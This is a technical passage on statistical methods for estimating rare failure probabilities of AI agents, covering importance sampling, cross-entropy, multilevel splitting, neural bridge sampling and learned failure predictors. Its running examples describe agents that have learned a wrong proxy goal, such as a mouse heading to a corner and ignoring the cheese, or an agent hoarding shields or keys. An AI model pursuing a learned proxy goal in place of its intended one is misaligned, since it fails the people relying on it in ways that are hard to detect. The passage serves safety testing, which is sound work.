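A proposal that works at one threshold may not work at the next, so theorists study a sequence of problems in which the failure probability p shrinks toward zero. An estimator has *bounded relative error* if the relative error of a single run stays below a fixed limit as p shrinks. The number of runs needed for a given accuracy then also has a fixed upper limit, however rare the failure is.

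*Logarithmic efficiency* is a weaker condition:

ln E[w²I] / (2 ln p) → 1 as p → 0.

The average squared weight E[w²I] is never smaller than p², so the best possible limit for the ratio is 1. Plain sampling has w = 1 everywhere, so the average is p and the ratio is 1/2. A logarithmically efficient estimator may need more runs as failures get rarer, but the number of runs grows more slowly than any power of 1/p.

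In the normal example, with the mean always at the threshold b, E[w²I]/p² grows roughly as 1.25b. The estimator is therefore logarithmically efficient but does not have bounded relative error. The distinction matters little here, because raising the threshold from 5 to 10 cuts p to 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴ but only about doubles the number of draws needed, to about 1,200.

Neither property ensures that the tester can tell how accurate the estimate is. A confidence interval relies on the variance of the observed weights, and how reliable that variance is depends on higher moments, such as the average fourth power. L'Ecuyer and colleagues point out that the relative variance is often harder to estimate than the probability itself.

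### How tilting produces the guarantee

Large-deviations theory describes how fast the probability of an unusual average shrinks as the number of terms grows. Suppose m independent random nudges X₁, ..., X_m push an agent off course, and it fails if their average is at least a, a value well above normal. For large m, the failure probability is roughly e^(−mI(a)), where I(a) is the decay rate. For standard normal nudges, I(a) = a²/2.

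Exponential tilting multiplies the density of each nudge by e^(tx), so that large values become more common, and rescales the result:

g(x) = e^(tx − λ(t)) f(x), where λ(t) = ln E[e^(tX)].

The tester chooses t so that the tilted nudges have mean a, which puts a typical run at the edge of failure. If the nudges in a run add up to S, the run's weight is e^(−tS + mλ(t)). Every failing run has S ≥ ma, so its weight is at most e^(−m(ta − λ(t))). For this choice of t, ta − λ(t) equals the decay rate I(a), so a failing run's weight is at most e^(−mI(a)). The average squared weight is therefore at most e^(−2mI(a)), which shrinks at the same exponential rate as p², so the estimator is logarithmically efficient.

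For normal variables, tilting only shifts the mean, as in the example above. In *Efficient large deviation estimation based on importance sampling*, Guyader and Touchette (2020) also work through waiting times that follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, which tilting changes to an exponential distribution with mean a. They note that moving the mean past the edge of the failure region makes failure typical but loses the efficiency.

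The proof assumes that every failure lies on the far side of the edge. With several variables, this means that the whole failure region lies beyond a flat boundary through the most likely failure point, called the *dominating point*. Convex regions (those with no dents or gaps) meet this condition. When a region doesn't, a tester can sometimes cover it with several half-spaces, each with its own dominating point, and draw from a mixture of tilted distributions.

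The tilt can also change during the run. Dupuis and Wang (2005), in *Subsolutions of an Isaacs equation and efficient schemes for importance sampling*, choose each step's tilt from the run's current state and the time left. They derive the tilts from a function that satisfies a certain differential inequality. The function's value at the start of the run gives a guaranteed minimum rate at which the average squared weight shrinks. Building the function requires a formula for how the system moves at each step. Such a formula may be available for a queue, but there is none for an agent that chooses its moves with a large network inside a game engine.

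### Proposals that are not optimal

Most testers will have a proposal distribution with no proven guarantee. In *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*, Choi and Glynn (2025) studied how such proposals behave when the sample is too small. For averages of independent terms, the number of runs required is roughly e^K, where K is the relative entropy between the true distribution of failures, g*, and the proposal, g (the average of ln(g*/g) over true failures).

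With fewer runs, the outcome depends on which way the proposal is wrong. If the tilt is too weak, the tester probably sees no failures and reports zero, while too strong a tilt produces plenty of failures but in effect estimates the probability of a smaller, more extreme event. In the normal example with mean 10, a sample of 570 nearly always consists entirely of failures, yet a typical estimate is about 5 × 10⁻¹², more than 50,000 times too low. That is roughly the probability of exceeding 6.8, because the sample seldom includes anything much lower. By the e^K rule, even getting near the right order of magnitude takes roughly 540,000 draws.

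Choosing a proposal with the right mean isn't always enough. In one experiment, Choi and Glynn estimated the probability that the average of exponentially distributed variables with mean 1 exceeds 1.3. They compared two proposals with mean 1.3, one exponential and one normal. With the same number of runs, the normal proposal gave much lower estimates.

The sample variance is a poor warning sign in these cases, because the tester may find many failures with moderate, similar weights and still miss the most probable part of the failure region.

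The exact variance can mislead in the opposite direction, by making an accurate estimate look unreliable. Suppose failure means Z > 5 or Z < −6, and the proposal is again normal with mean 5. Any draw below −6 would have a weight above 10¹⁸, which makes the variance about 4 × 10¹⁶ times that of plain sampling. But the chance of such a draw is about 10⁻²⁸, so in practice the estimate settles on P(Z > 5), which is only 0.3% below the right answer. Choi and Glynn use a similar two-sided example to argue that the better estimator depends on the budget and the accuracy required. As the sample grows, the error shrinks, levels off when only the unvisited side's contribution is missing, and shrinks again once the sample is large enough to reach that side. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) likewise argues that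 criteria based on variance can be too strict.

This is reassuring only if someone knows that the unvisited side contains little of the failure probability. If that side began at −5.1 instead of −6, it would contain 37% of the failure probability, and the draws would look the same.

A simple safeguard against a bad proposal is to take half the runs from the reference distribution. The combined proposal density is then at least f(x)/2 everywhere, so no weight can exceed 2 and the variance is at most about twice that of plain sampling. However, the weights of the failures found by steering roughly double, and the half of the runs taken from the reference distribution still finds rare failures no faster than plain sampling does.

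### Which assumptions hold for a neural policy

The estimator requires the tester to compute the density ratio f(x)/g(x) for each run. This is often possible for a neural policy in a simulator. If the tester changes only the distribution of levels, the policy's action probabilities cancel out of the ratio, so the network can be a black box. If the level generator is too complicated to have a usable density, the tester can instead change the distribution of the random numbers fed into it, because their original distribution is known. A policy that picks actions at random normally supplies their probabilities too. The assumption fails for real users and real streets, where the tester has samples of past situations but no formula for how likely each one was.

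Exponential tilting also requires light tails, meaning that E[e^(tX)] is finite for some positive t. Normal noise and bounded quantities such as maze positions satisfy this, but the length of a user's conversation may not. With heavy tails, a large total usually comes from one enormous value, and tilting would imitate this poorly because it slightly raises every value.

The efficiency proofs also assume a sequence of ever rarer problems, in which a number such as m or b controls the rarity. A test of a particular agent on a particular set of levels has no obvious equivalent of this number. A tester could invent one, such as the fraction of levels with the coin out of place, but lowering that fraction only makes the failures less probable. It doesn't move them further into a tail, so the tilting argument doesn't help find them.

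Knowledge of the most likely failures is the hardest requirement to meet. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors*, show how to find these failures for some networks. They assume normally distributed inputs and a network with piecewise-linear parts, such as ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. A failure is an output above a threshold. Because they know all the network's weights, they can write the search for the most probable failing input as a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. They find that input, exclude the half-space beyond it, and search what is left, repeating until no failing inputs remain. Their proposal distribution is an equally weighted mixture of normal distributions centred on the points found, and they prove that it is logarithmically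 efficient.

In a two-variable test on a random forest (a predictor that averages decision trees), the relative error of the method rose from about 2.5 to 5 as failures became rarer, while the error for draws spread evenly over the input space rose from 5 to 40.

The result doesn't carry over easily to an agent. Each neuron adds variables to the integer program, which can become very slow to solve. An agent also runs its network repeatedly, with the environment responding in between, so "finishes the level without the coin" is not a threshold on one output. Bai and colleagues mention systems that contain a network as a possible application, but study the network's output alone as a first step.

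*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) doesn't require access to the network's weights, but it assumes that any point more extreme than a failure is also a failure. That may be reasonable for a car that has less and less time to brake, but it is less reliable for wrong goals. If a mouse has learned to go to the corner instead of to the cheese, moving the cheese farther from the corner can put it on the mouse's route, where the mouse will pick it up by accident and the failure will disappear.

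For a neural policy in a simulator, importance sampling usually remains unbiased but loses its efficiency guarantee. A tester can still use it, but has to learn the proposal distribution from simulator runs and has no proof that it covers the failures well.

### Learning the proposal by cross-entropy

The cross-entropy method is the standard way to learn a proposal distribution. The tester picks a family of distributions, such as normal distributions with an adjustable mean, and searches for the one closest to the ideal proposal g* in relative entropy. Choi and Glynn show that under some conditions, including a convex failure region, this also minimizes the number of runs required. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) lists aircraft collision avoidance among the method's uses and notes that testers usually choose families for which each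 update has an exact formula.

Since failures are too rare to fit a distribution to, the method approaches them through easier targets. It needs a score S(x) that is higher for runs closer to failure, with failure itself at S(x) ≥ s. The version in *Rare Events via Cross-Entropy Population Monte Carlo* (2021) works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of runs from the current proposal, starting with the reference distribution, and score them.
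2. Sort the scores and set a temporary threshold that only the top share of runs reaches, for example the top 10%. If this exceeds s, use s.
3. Fit the next proposal to the runs that reach the threshold, counting each run by its importance weight.
4. Repeat until the threshold reaches s, then draw a fresh batch from the final proposal to estimate p.

In the normal example, with large batches and a top share of 10%, the first threshold is 1.28. The draws above it average 1.76, which becomes the new mean. Later rounds move the mean to 3.32, 4.80 and finally 5.19. An estimate from the last proposal needs about 570 draws for a 10% error, the same as with the mean at 5. With 1,000 draws a round, the tester finds a nearly optimal proposal in 4,000 draws, without knowing in advance where to look.

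Now suppose the tester learns only whether each draw exceeded 5. In the first batch of 1,000, every score is almost certainly 0. The threshold is then 0, every draw reaches it, and the fitted proposal matches the starting distribution, apart from random noise. Only about one batch in 3,500 contains a failure. Even then, the tester would learn little about other failures by fitting to a single one.

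An improved version replaces the yes-or-no cutoff at each stage with a smooth curve. *Cross-entropy-based importance sampling with failure-informed dimension reduction for rare event simulation* (2020) explains that this lets every run in a batch help fit the next proposal, not just the top share. It still requires an underlying score to smooth. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) reports that the improved version performs worse at extremely small probabilities, and that its estimates are less stable when the failure region has several separate parts.

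A test for a wrong goal nearly always has a yes-or-no outcome, so the tester has to supply a separate score to guide the search. The method can work only as well as that score guides it toward failures.

### Weights over long runs

When the proposal changes an agent's actions or the environment's noise at every step, the run's weight is the product of all the per-step ratios. Small changes add up quickly. The usual measure of the damage is the effective sample size,

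ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²,

which equals the number of runs if all the weights are the same and falls toward 1 if a single run dominates.

Suppose an agent makes a 50–50 choice at each step, and the proposal changes the odds to 55–45. The logarithm of the per-step ratio then has a variance of about 0.01. Over 1,000 independent steps, the variances add up to 10. If the total weight is lognormal (its logarithm follows a normal distribution), the effective share of the sample is

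ESS/n ≈ e^(−10) ≈ 1/22,000.

A million weighted runs are then about as informative as 45 equally weighted ones. About one run in 1,300 supplies half of the total weight. The sample variance is even less reliable, because half of the average squared weight comes from runs that occur about once in eight billion. A smaller batch can miss these runs and make the estimate look much more reliable than it is.

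The effective sample size over all runs can also make the estimate look far worse than it is. In the normal example with mean 5, the ratio of effective sample size to draws is about one in 70 billion, yet 570 draws are enough. This is because only failures enter the estimate, and their weights are fairly even. Yang and colleagues therefore also calculate the ratio for failures alone, which equals 1/(1 + D) in a large enough sample and is 30% in the normal example. They caution that a high observed ratio doesn't prove good coverage, because it leaves out the weights of failures that were never sampled.

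Long runs cause the most trouble when much of the steering has no bearing on the failure. If only 20 decisions near the coin affect whether the agent takes it, changing the odds at the other 980 only adds variation to the weights. Steering just the 20 that matter would reduce the total variance to 0.2 and raise the effective share to 82%, but the tester would have to know which decisions they are.

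If a tester steers only the choice of level and lets the agent act as usual, the weight is set before the first step, so the length of the run does not affect it. The weight can still degenerate if the level has many variables, since nudging 1,000 independent wall positions by the same small amount gives the same figure of one in 22,000. A mouse that heads for the corner will do so in nearly any maze where the cheese is elsewhere, so steering the level is probably the better choice for this sort of wrong goal. It is less useful in Monster Gridworld, where the situation that reveals the wrong goal arises only after the agent has spent many steps destroying the monsters.

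## Splitting: reaching a rare failure in stages

With splitting, a tester could run Monster Gridworld normally, save the runs in which the agent happens to destroy several monsters early, and continue each saved run several times with fresh randomness. Repeating this each time another monster is destroyed would soon give plenty of runs with no monsters left. The agent and the game follow their ordinary rules throughout, so the tester avoids the long product of density ratios that comes from changing the odds at every step. The tester corrects for the copying by tracking the share of runs that got through each stage.

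### One algorithm with several names

Splitting replaces one rare event with a chain of more common ones. Let F₁, F₂, ..., F_K be events that each contain the next, with F_K the failure itself. Then

p = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × ... × P(F_K | F_(K−1)).

The chain comes from an importance function, which scores how close a situation or unfinished run is to failure. Each event in the chain is a score above a higher level. The usual procedure is:

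1. Draw N runs from the reference distribution and give each the highest score it reaches.
2. Rank the runs and set a level that only the top share reaches, for example the top 10%.
3. Discard the runs below the level and copy the survivors until there are N runs again.
4. Move the copies, so that they differ from one another but all still reach the level.
5. Repeat from step 2 until a good share of the runs are failures, then multiply the surviving shares together, including the final share of failures.

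The cross-entropy method also raises its threshold in this way, but it fits a distribution to the best runs, whereas splitting carries forward the runs themselves.

The main variants differ in step 4. Structural engineers use subset simulation, which Siu-Kui Au and James Beck introduced in 2001 for buildings and bridges in earthquakes. All the randomness is in a list of input variables, and *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (Zuev, 2015) explains how to change them. For each variable, the tester proposes a random change and accepts it with probability min(1, f(new)/f(old)), where f is the reference density. If the changed situation still scores above the level, it becomes the next sample; otherwise, the tester counts the old one again. This rule keeps the copies distributed like ordinary situations that score above the level. In a maze, a change might shift the cheese or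 a wall.

Frédéric Cérou and Arnaud Guyader proposed adaptive multilevel splitting in 2007, and it is often applied to runs that unfold over time. In *On the Asymptotic Normality of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2018), Cérou, Delyon and colleagues analyse a version that discards only the run with the lowest peak score at each step. The tester picks another run at random, copies its history up to the moment it first passed that peak, and simulates the rest afresh. If all N runs have reached failure after J replacements, the estimated failure probability is (1 − 1/N)^J. This estimate is unbiased under quite general conditions. The method needs a simulator that can restart from a saved state, but it doesn't require probability densities.

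*Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) treats subset simulation and adaptive multilevel splitting as two names for the same method. An older version fixes the levels in advance and lets the number of runs vary. Kahn and Harris described it in 1951 for particles passing through a shield. A particle that enters a more important region becomes two, each with half the weight.

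With fixed levels, the number of copies made of each run strongly affects how many runs there are at later levels. *Multilevel Splitting for Estimating Rare Event Probabilities* (Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues, 1999) shows for a class of simple models that if a fraction ρ of runs reach the next level, each run should be split into 1/ρ copies, so that on average one copy gets through. With six levels and ρ = 0.1, ten copies keep the number of runs steady, while twenty would multiply it by 64 and five would shrink it to a sixty-fourth.

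### What the stages save

Suppose the failure probability p is 10⁻⁶ and the tester splits the path to failure into six stages, each with a 0.1 chance of being reached from the one before. With 1,000 independent samples per stage, the estimate for each stage has a relative variance of (1 − 0.1)/(0.1 × 1,000) = 0.009. Small relative variances approximately add when independent estimates are multiplied, so the total is about 0.054 and the relative error is about 23%. This takes 6,000 runs, while plain sampling needs about 1.9 × 10⁷ for the same accuracy.

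The advantage grows as failures get rarer. Estimating a probability of 10⁻¹² takes twelve stages, and keeping the error at 23% requires 2,000 samples per stage, or 24,000 runs in total.

The exact size of the steps matters little. With independent samples, the total number needed for a given accuracy is proportional to (1 − ρ)/(ρ(ln ρ)²), where ρ is the share that survives each stage. This number is lowest near ρ = 0.2. It is about 10% higher at 0.1 and 4% higher at 0.3, but three times as high at 0.01. *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (2026) gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the range for ρ when the levels are chosen adaptively.

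Assuming that the runs are independent is optimistic, because after the first stage all 1,000 descend from 100 survivors, and a copy that has barely changed since it was made adds little information. If the 1,000 copies at each later stage give only as much information as 250 independent samples, the relative error rises from 23% to about 43%. Returning to 23% would then take about 3.5 times as many runs.

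This correlation depends heavily on how far the copies move. Small moves leave the copies close together, while large moves mostly land below the level, so the tester has to count the old copy again. Zuev recommends adjusting the size of the moves until 30% to 50% of them stay above the level.

In one of Zuev's examples, failure occurs when the sum of two standard normal variables exceeds 9, which has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰. Subset simulation, using 1,000 samples per level and 9,100 in total, estimated this probability as 1.58 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is 58% too high. Plain sampling with the same number of samples would almost certainly have returned zero. Subset simulation also gave accurate estimates with 1,000 variables. Both examples favour the method, because failure is defined by the sum of the variables, which makes that sum a perfect importance function.

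### The ideal importance function

The best importance function is the probability of eventually failing from the present state, which researchers in molecular dynamics call the committor. Cérou and colleagues' formula for the variance of the estimate shows why. One part, −p² ln p/N, is unavoidable. The other depends on how much the chance of eventual failure varies among runs that have just reached the same level. If the importance function is that chance, these runs are all equally likely to fail, so it doesn't matter which ones the tester copies, and the second part is zero.

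For p = 10⁻⁶ and N = 1,000, the remaining relative error is about 12%. The search starts with 1,000 runs and makes about 13,800 replacements, each simulated only from the point where it was copied.

Computing this function exactly would make the search unnecessary, and estimating it by plain sampling is no easier. Pigeon, Stoltz and Lelièvre (2026), in *Approximating committor functions*, point out that estimating the chance of failure from a state takes more trial runs when that chance is smaller. The tester would need a separate set of runs for every state.

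Adaptive splitting uses only the ranking of the runs, so a score that gets every probability wrong can still work as well as the ideal one if it puts the states in the right order. Rough approximations are therefore worth trying. *Coupling rare event algorithms with data-based learned committor functions* (2021) reports that a score learned from a few observed transitions gave much more precise results than one designed by hand.

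Pigeon and colleagues alternate between running splitting with the current score and training a neural network on the resulting runs to predict the chance of reaching the target. The network then becomes the next score. To start, they need to know only the starting region and the target region. Their test problems have just two dimensions, so they are much simpler than an agent playing a game.

Under Cérou and colleagues' conditions, even with a poor importance function, the variance of splitting for large N is at most twice that of plain sampling with N runs. This bound doesn't account for the computation used by the replacements. At p = 10⁻⁶ there are about 14 replacements for each original run, so if each takes as much computation as a full run, splitting could be about 30 times less efficient than plain sampling. Importance sampling has no comparable limit on its variance, because a single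 run can have an enormous weight.

### Levels that follow the likely path to failure

Suppose a walking robot usually falls by leaning back to brake and then slipping. A tester who scores runs by how far the robot leans forward will discard most of the runs that were about to end in a fall, even though leaning forward can also cause one.

Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues studied this problem in general in *A large deviations perspective on the efficiency of multilevel splitting* (1998). They found that the levels have to be consistent with the most likely path to failure, whether the number of levels is fixed or grows as failure becomes rarer. Their necessary conditions also show that splitting will often fail to be asymptotically optimal even with well-chosen levels. The good results in their 1999 paper are for models where a run can enter each level in only a limited number of ways.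 A queue may be such a model, but a simulated robot can reach the same lean with its legs in countless positions, some much more dangerous than others.

A small example shows how large the loss can be. Suppose one run in a thousand reaches the third level. Of those, 1% go on to fail with probability 0.1 and the rest almost never fail, so p is again 10⁻⁶. Among 1,000 independent runs at that level, only about 10 belong to that 1%, and this number varies by chance by about 3. That variation contributes a relative error of about 32%, more than all six stages of the earlier example combined. If the score also ranks those ten runs below the others, the next cut will probably remove them all, and the search may settle on the wrong region.

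With fixed levels, a bad importance function can also make the number of runs grow out of control. If each level multiplies the runs by ten and half of those reach the next level, the number of runs grows fivefold per level. *Splitting for Rare Event Simulation: A Large Deviation Approach to Design and Analysis* (Dean and Dupuis, 2007) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for avoiding this. Roughly, copying between any two points must not add runs faster than they are lost along the way.

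Their condition uses subsolutions, the functions from which Dupuis and Wang derived importance-sampling tilts. Splitting can use a less restrictive kind of subsolution, so suitable functions are easier to find, but finding one for a neural policy is still difficult because there is no formula for how the system moves. Adaptive splitting avoids the explosion by keeping N fixed, but a misleading score still increases its variance.

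### Neural bridge sampling

Splitting came to neural networks through image recognition. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that Webb and colleagues applied adaptive multilevel splitting to the inputs of computer vision models in 2019. An image classifier provides a convenient importance function because it gives every label a numerical score, so a tester can measure how close the best wrong label is to overtaking the right one. Parulekar and Liu apply the method to the internal activations of language models.

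Neural bridge sampling is the most developed example for autonomous systems that act over time. *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) presents the method, whose intended uses include self-driving cars. It assumes a known reference density f(x) and a continuous safety score h(x), and a failure occurs when h(x) is at or below a threshold c. In a rocket landing, for example, the score is lower the farther the rocket lands from the centre of the pad.

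Ordinary splitting removes every run on the wrong side of a level. Neural bridge sampling replaces this hard cutoff with a smooth penalty, using a series of intermediate distributions with densities proportional to

f(x) × e^(−β max(0, h(x) − c)).

At β = 0 this is the reference distribution. As β rises, safe situations lose density, with safer ones losing more, while failures keep theirs. In the limit only failures remain. The algorithm uses the current samples to set each increase in β so that neighbouring distributions overlap.

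The smooth penalty also lets the algorithm use the gradient of the safety score to move samples toward failure while keeping them correctly distributed. A neural network called a normalizing flow transforms the samples to resemble draws from a standard normal distribution. This makes oddly shaped regions easier to move through and increases the overlap between neighbouring distributions. The final estimate is the product of the ratios between the total masses of successive distributions and a correction for any final samples that are still safe.

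Sinha and colleagues prove that the number of stages K grows in proportion to ln(1/p). The relative mean-square error is at most about 2KD/N, where D is larger when neighbouring distributions overlap less. If D stays bounded, the efficiency gain over plain sampling grows like 1/(p(ln p)²) as failures get rarer. The proof assumes many samples and enough moves at each stage for them to spread through the whole intermediate distribution. The second assumption is harder to check, because samples stuck in one area can appear to have converged.

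They compared the methods with equal budgets of between 50,000 and 100,000 simulator calls. The table converts their mean-square errors over ten trials into relative errors:

| System | Failure probability | Plain sampling | Adaptive multilevel splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic problem | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 109% | 13% | 7% |
| MountainCar | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 49% | 74% | 31% |
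| Rocket 1 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 105% | 18% | 10% |
| Rocket 2 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 29% | 12% | 9% |
| CarRacing, attention agent | about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 104% | 101% | 48% |
| CarRacing, world-model agent | about 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 98% | 90% | 35% |

In MountainCar, a controller has to drive an underpowered car up a hill. An earlier team had formally proved that this controller would succeed from a range of starting positions if the car began at rest. Sinha and colleagues gave the car a tiny random starting speed, and it failed to reach the required score about once in 60,000 runs. The failures formed a highly irregular region that the copies could not easily move around in, and ordinary splitting did worse than plain sampling.

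The driving test used CarRacing, a game with randomly generated tracks, not a simulation of road traffic. Both agents averaged about 900 points, but the attention agent was more than twice as likely to score 150 or less. The reference probabilities come from two million plain runs, which means about 50 failures for one agent and 19 for the other, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The simulator couldn't supply gradients, so the researchers estimated them from a statistical approximation of the score. Ordinary splitting barely improved on plain sampling in this test.

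These experiments measure low scores, missed landings and a car's failure to climb a hill, but not whether an agent competently pursued another goal. Sinha and colleagues found that in CarRacing runs with somewhat higher scores, up to 225, the tracks tended to have large changes in radius and angle between neighbouring checkpoints. This suggests that the agents were struggling with difficult bends rather than pursuing a wrong goal they had learned.

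### A graded score for a wrong goal

Distance to a collision usually shrinks smoothly as a car approaches a crash, but there may be no similar measure when an agent has learned the wrong goal. For example, a mouse that always takes the same route to the corner collects the cheese and has zero regret if the cheese is on that route. If the cheese is one square to the side, the mouse misses it and has the highest possible relative regret. All successful runs have zero regret, so splitting can't use regret to rank them.

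A similar problem arises in sums of heavy-tailed variables, where a single enormous term usually causes the failure. Blanchet and Shi (2013), in *Efficient Splitting-Based Rare Event Simulation Algorithms for Heavy-Tailed Sums*, explain that a run looks ordinary until just before the large jump, so there are no promising runs to copy. They split each random draw by how extreme it is, rather than the run by how large the sum has become.

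The corresponding approach for an agent would be to score a level by how unusual its features are, such as the coin's position. This requires no guess about the proxy goal, but it takes a lot of computation when there are many features. In Blanchet and Shi's scheme, with ten splitting levels per variable and two copies at each split, the expected number of copies is 6ⁿ for n variables, which is 1,296 for four variables and about 4 × 10¹⁵ for twenty. Most of the unusual features will also have nothing to do with the agent's goal.

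Where possible, it is better to score how close a run is to a distinguishing situation, and to test the agent's goal only in the last stage. In Monster Gridworld, the number of monsters left is a graded score for this. It doesn't measure the agent's preference for shields, but once the monsters are gone, an agent with the wrong goal will often collect needless shields, so the failure is no longer rare in the final stage. In Keys and Chests, the score could be the number of surplus keys.

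Splitting also helps when the score guides the search only part of the way to failure. Suppose p = 10⁻⁶, and the score guides the search through three stages, each reached with probability 0.1 from the one before, after which one run in a thousand fails without warning. With 1,000 independent samples in each of the first three stages and 37,000 runs in the last, the relative error is again about 23%. This takes 40,000 runs in total, nearly seven times as many as six guided stages would need, but plain sampling would need more than 400 times as many as this.

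Both scores depend on some idea of the proxy goal. A tester would be unlikely to count surplus keys without suspecting that the agent values keys for their own sake. The agent's action probabilities might provide a score less tied to a particular proxy goal. If an agent sometimes seeks the coin and sometimes ignores it, its probability of turning toward the coin may fall gradually as the level changes. An agent that has never learned to seek the coin may show no such trend.

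A separate difficulty is that copying adds no information when the agent and the game are both deterministic, because every run restarted from the same saved state is identical. Cérou and colleagues likewise note that one of their assumptions can fail for a system that moves without randomness.

One remedy is to add noise to the agent's actions, but the estimate then applies to a noisier agent than the one the developers plan to deploy. For a deterministic agent, it is usually better to copy the situation and alter the copy, as in subset simulation, by moving the cheese a square or shifting a wall. The change must be small enough to preserve most of what made the situation promising. Many games generate a whole level from one number, the random seed, and changing the seed even by 1 normally produces an unrelated level, so the tester has to alter the level itself or the individual random draws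 behind it.

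## Finding an importance function for simulated agents

The cross-entropy method and splitting both need a score that rises as failure gets closer. A predictor trained on past failures could provide one, but testers often start with an agent they have never seen fail. The humanoid that Uesato and colleagues tested falls only about once in 110,000 episodes, so collecting 100 falls by plain sampling would take about 11 million episodes, far more than its entire training. *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* (Lorek, Nowak and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the cold-start barrier and treats it separately from fitting the proposal distribution, because a method can't learn from failures until it has found some.

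The guidance therefore has to come from somewhere other than the agent's own record. Researchers have tried weaker versions of the same agent, adversaries trained to cause failures, and estimates of regret.

### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

An agent fails much more often early in training, and its developers may already have records of those runs. Uesato and colleagues used such records to train a network f(x) that predicts the probability of failure from the starting condition x (a standing pose for the humanoid, the shape of the track for the car). The network's other inputs are how far training had progressed and how much noise the training method was adding to the agent's actions. They left out the earliest runs, when failures were very frequent, and kept the last 200,000 episodes for the humanoid and the last 150,000 for the car.

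Each search for a fall drew 10,000 random poses, ran the humanoid only from the pose that f rated most dangerous, and repeated these steps until the humanoid fell. The median search took 33 episodes with 10,000 poses per draw and 173 with 1,000.

Estimating the failure probability requires a proposal distribution. Let f(x) be the true chance of failure from x, and let r(x) be the proposal density divided by the reference density, so that r averages 1 over the reference distribution. The variance of the estimate is smallest when E[f/r] is smallest. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

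(E[√f])² ≤ E[f/r] × E[r] = E[f/r],

and the two sides are equal when r is proportional to √f. The best proposal therefore samples each start in proportion to its ordinary probability times the square root of its chance of failure. A pose from which the humanoid falls 1% of the time gets a tenth as many runs as an equally common pose from which it always falls, rather than a hundredth. If every pose either always or never leads to a fall, √f equals f, and the formula gives the ideal proposal described earlier.

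In practice, the tester uses the learned network in place of the true f. The tester draws a pose from the reference distribution and keeps it with probability √f(x). The importance weight of a kept pose is Z/√f(x), where Z is the average of √f over a large sample of poses from the reference distribution. Choosing poses and computing Z require only the network, which takes much less computation to run than the simulator. The estimate stays unbiased even if the network is inaccurate, provided the network never outputs zero for a starting pose that can lead to failure.

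For the median humanoid, the search took about 6 minutes on average to find a fall, compared with 77 hours for plain sampling. It was still 61 times faster when the 70 minutes spent training the predictor were included. Uesato and colleagues also tried rerunning the starts that had caused failures in training, most recent first. This took a median of about 10,000 episodes to find a failure for the humanoid, but one of the five humanoid agents had learned to handle every saved start while still failing from others. Rerunning saved starts didn't help at all with the car.

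Steering helped much less with estimating the failure probability than with finding one failure. For driving, it cut the number of episodes needed by a factor of 14 for estimating the probability and 198 for finding a failure. For the humanoid, the factors were 34 and 3,100. A simple example shows how coverage causes this gap.

Suppose one pose in a million is so unstable that the humanoid falls half the time, and one in a thousand is slightly unstable, so that it falls 1% of the time. The overall failure probability is then 1.05 × 10⁻⁵, and 95% of falls start from slightly unstable poses. A search for a single fall can skip those poses. With a perfect predictor, it can start from the most unstable pose and find a fall in two runs on average, compared with about 95,000 for plain sampling, a speedup of about 48,000 times. An estimate of the failure probability has to include the slightly unstable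 poses, and most runs from them end without a fall. Reaching a 10% relative error therefore takes about 9,100 runs even with a perfect predictor, compared with about 9.5 million for plain sampling, a speedup of only about 1,000 times.

Errors in the predictor widen the gap. Suppose the humanoid falls half the time from every dangerous pose, but the network's predictions for half of these poses are 10,000 times too low. The search is unaffected because it uses the other half. The estimate, however, now needs about 5,000 runs instead of 100 to reach a 10% error. If the tester stops at 100 runs, there is about a 60% chance that the sample will include no falls from the underrated poses, in which case the estimate will be roughly half the true value. The variance in this example is finite, but as Lorek and colleagues warn, finite variance doesn't guarantee a stable estimate from a fixed number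 of runs.

Uesato and colleagues took some precautions against this. Training on weaker agents tends to make the ratings too high, and the humanoid's network gives higher ratings to poses unlike any it has seen. They also argue that their estimates would have varied wildly if the predictor had badly neglected some kind of failure. This is convincing for their agents because they had run 20 million plain episodes of the humanoid to find the true failure rate, but a tester who needs the method wouldn't have that check.

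If failures are only moderately rare, a tester can train a failure predictor on the current agent's own runs. He, Tian and colleagues (2026) did this in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* for a simulated four-legged robot that failed about once in 2,800 episodes. They labelled the last few steps before each failure as dangerous, which gave the predictor several examples per failure. They used the predictor mainly to choose situations for training the robot further, then repeated the process with the improved robot. After six rounds and an adjustment to the rule for switching between the old and new policies, the failure rate had fallen from 3.58 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.47 × 10⁻⁴.

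He and colleagues also tested a real robot arm that picks up a banana, using importance weights to correct for how they chose the test situations. The 50 weighted trials had an effective sample size of only 12.44 by the usual measure. The estimated failure rates were 3.7% for their method and 8.5% for a comparison method, but they call these estimates imprecise.

### When the goal settles late

This method assumes that earlier agents fail in ways related to the final agent's failures. Uesato and colleagues give a simple example in which the chance of failure is g(x) × h(θ), where g depends only on the start x and h only on the agent's version θ. The weaker versions fail often enough for g to be learned from their failures. An error in h doesn't change which starts are chosen, because it multiplies every rating by the same amount. The researchers acknowledge that the method is insufficient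 if the final agent fails in completely different ways.

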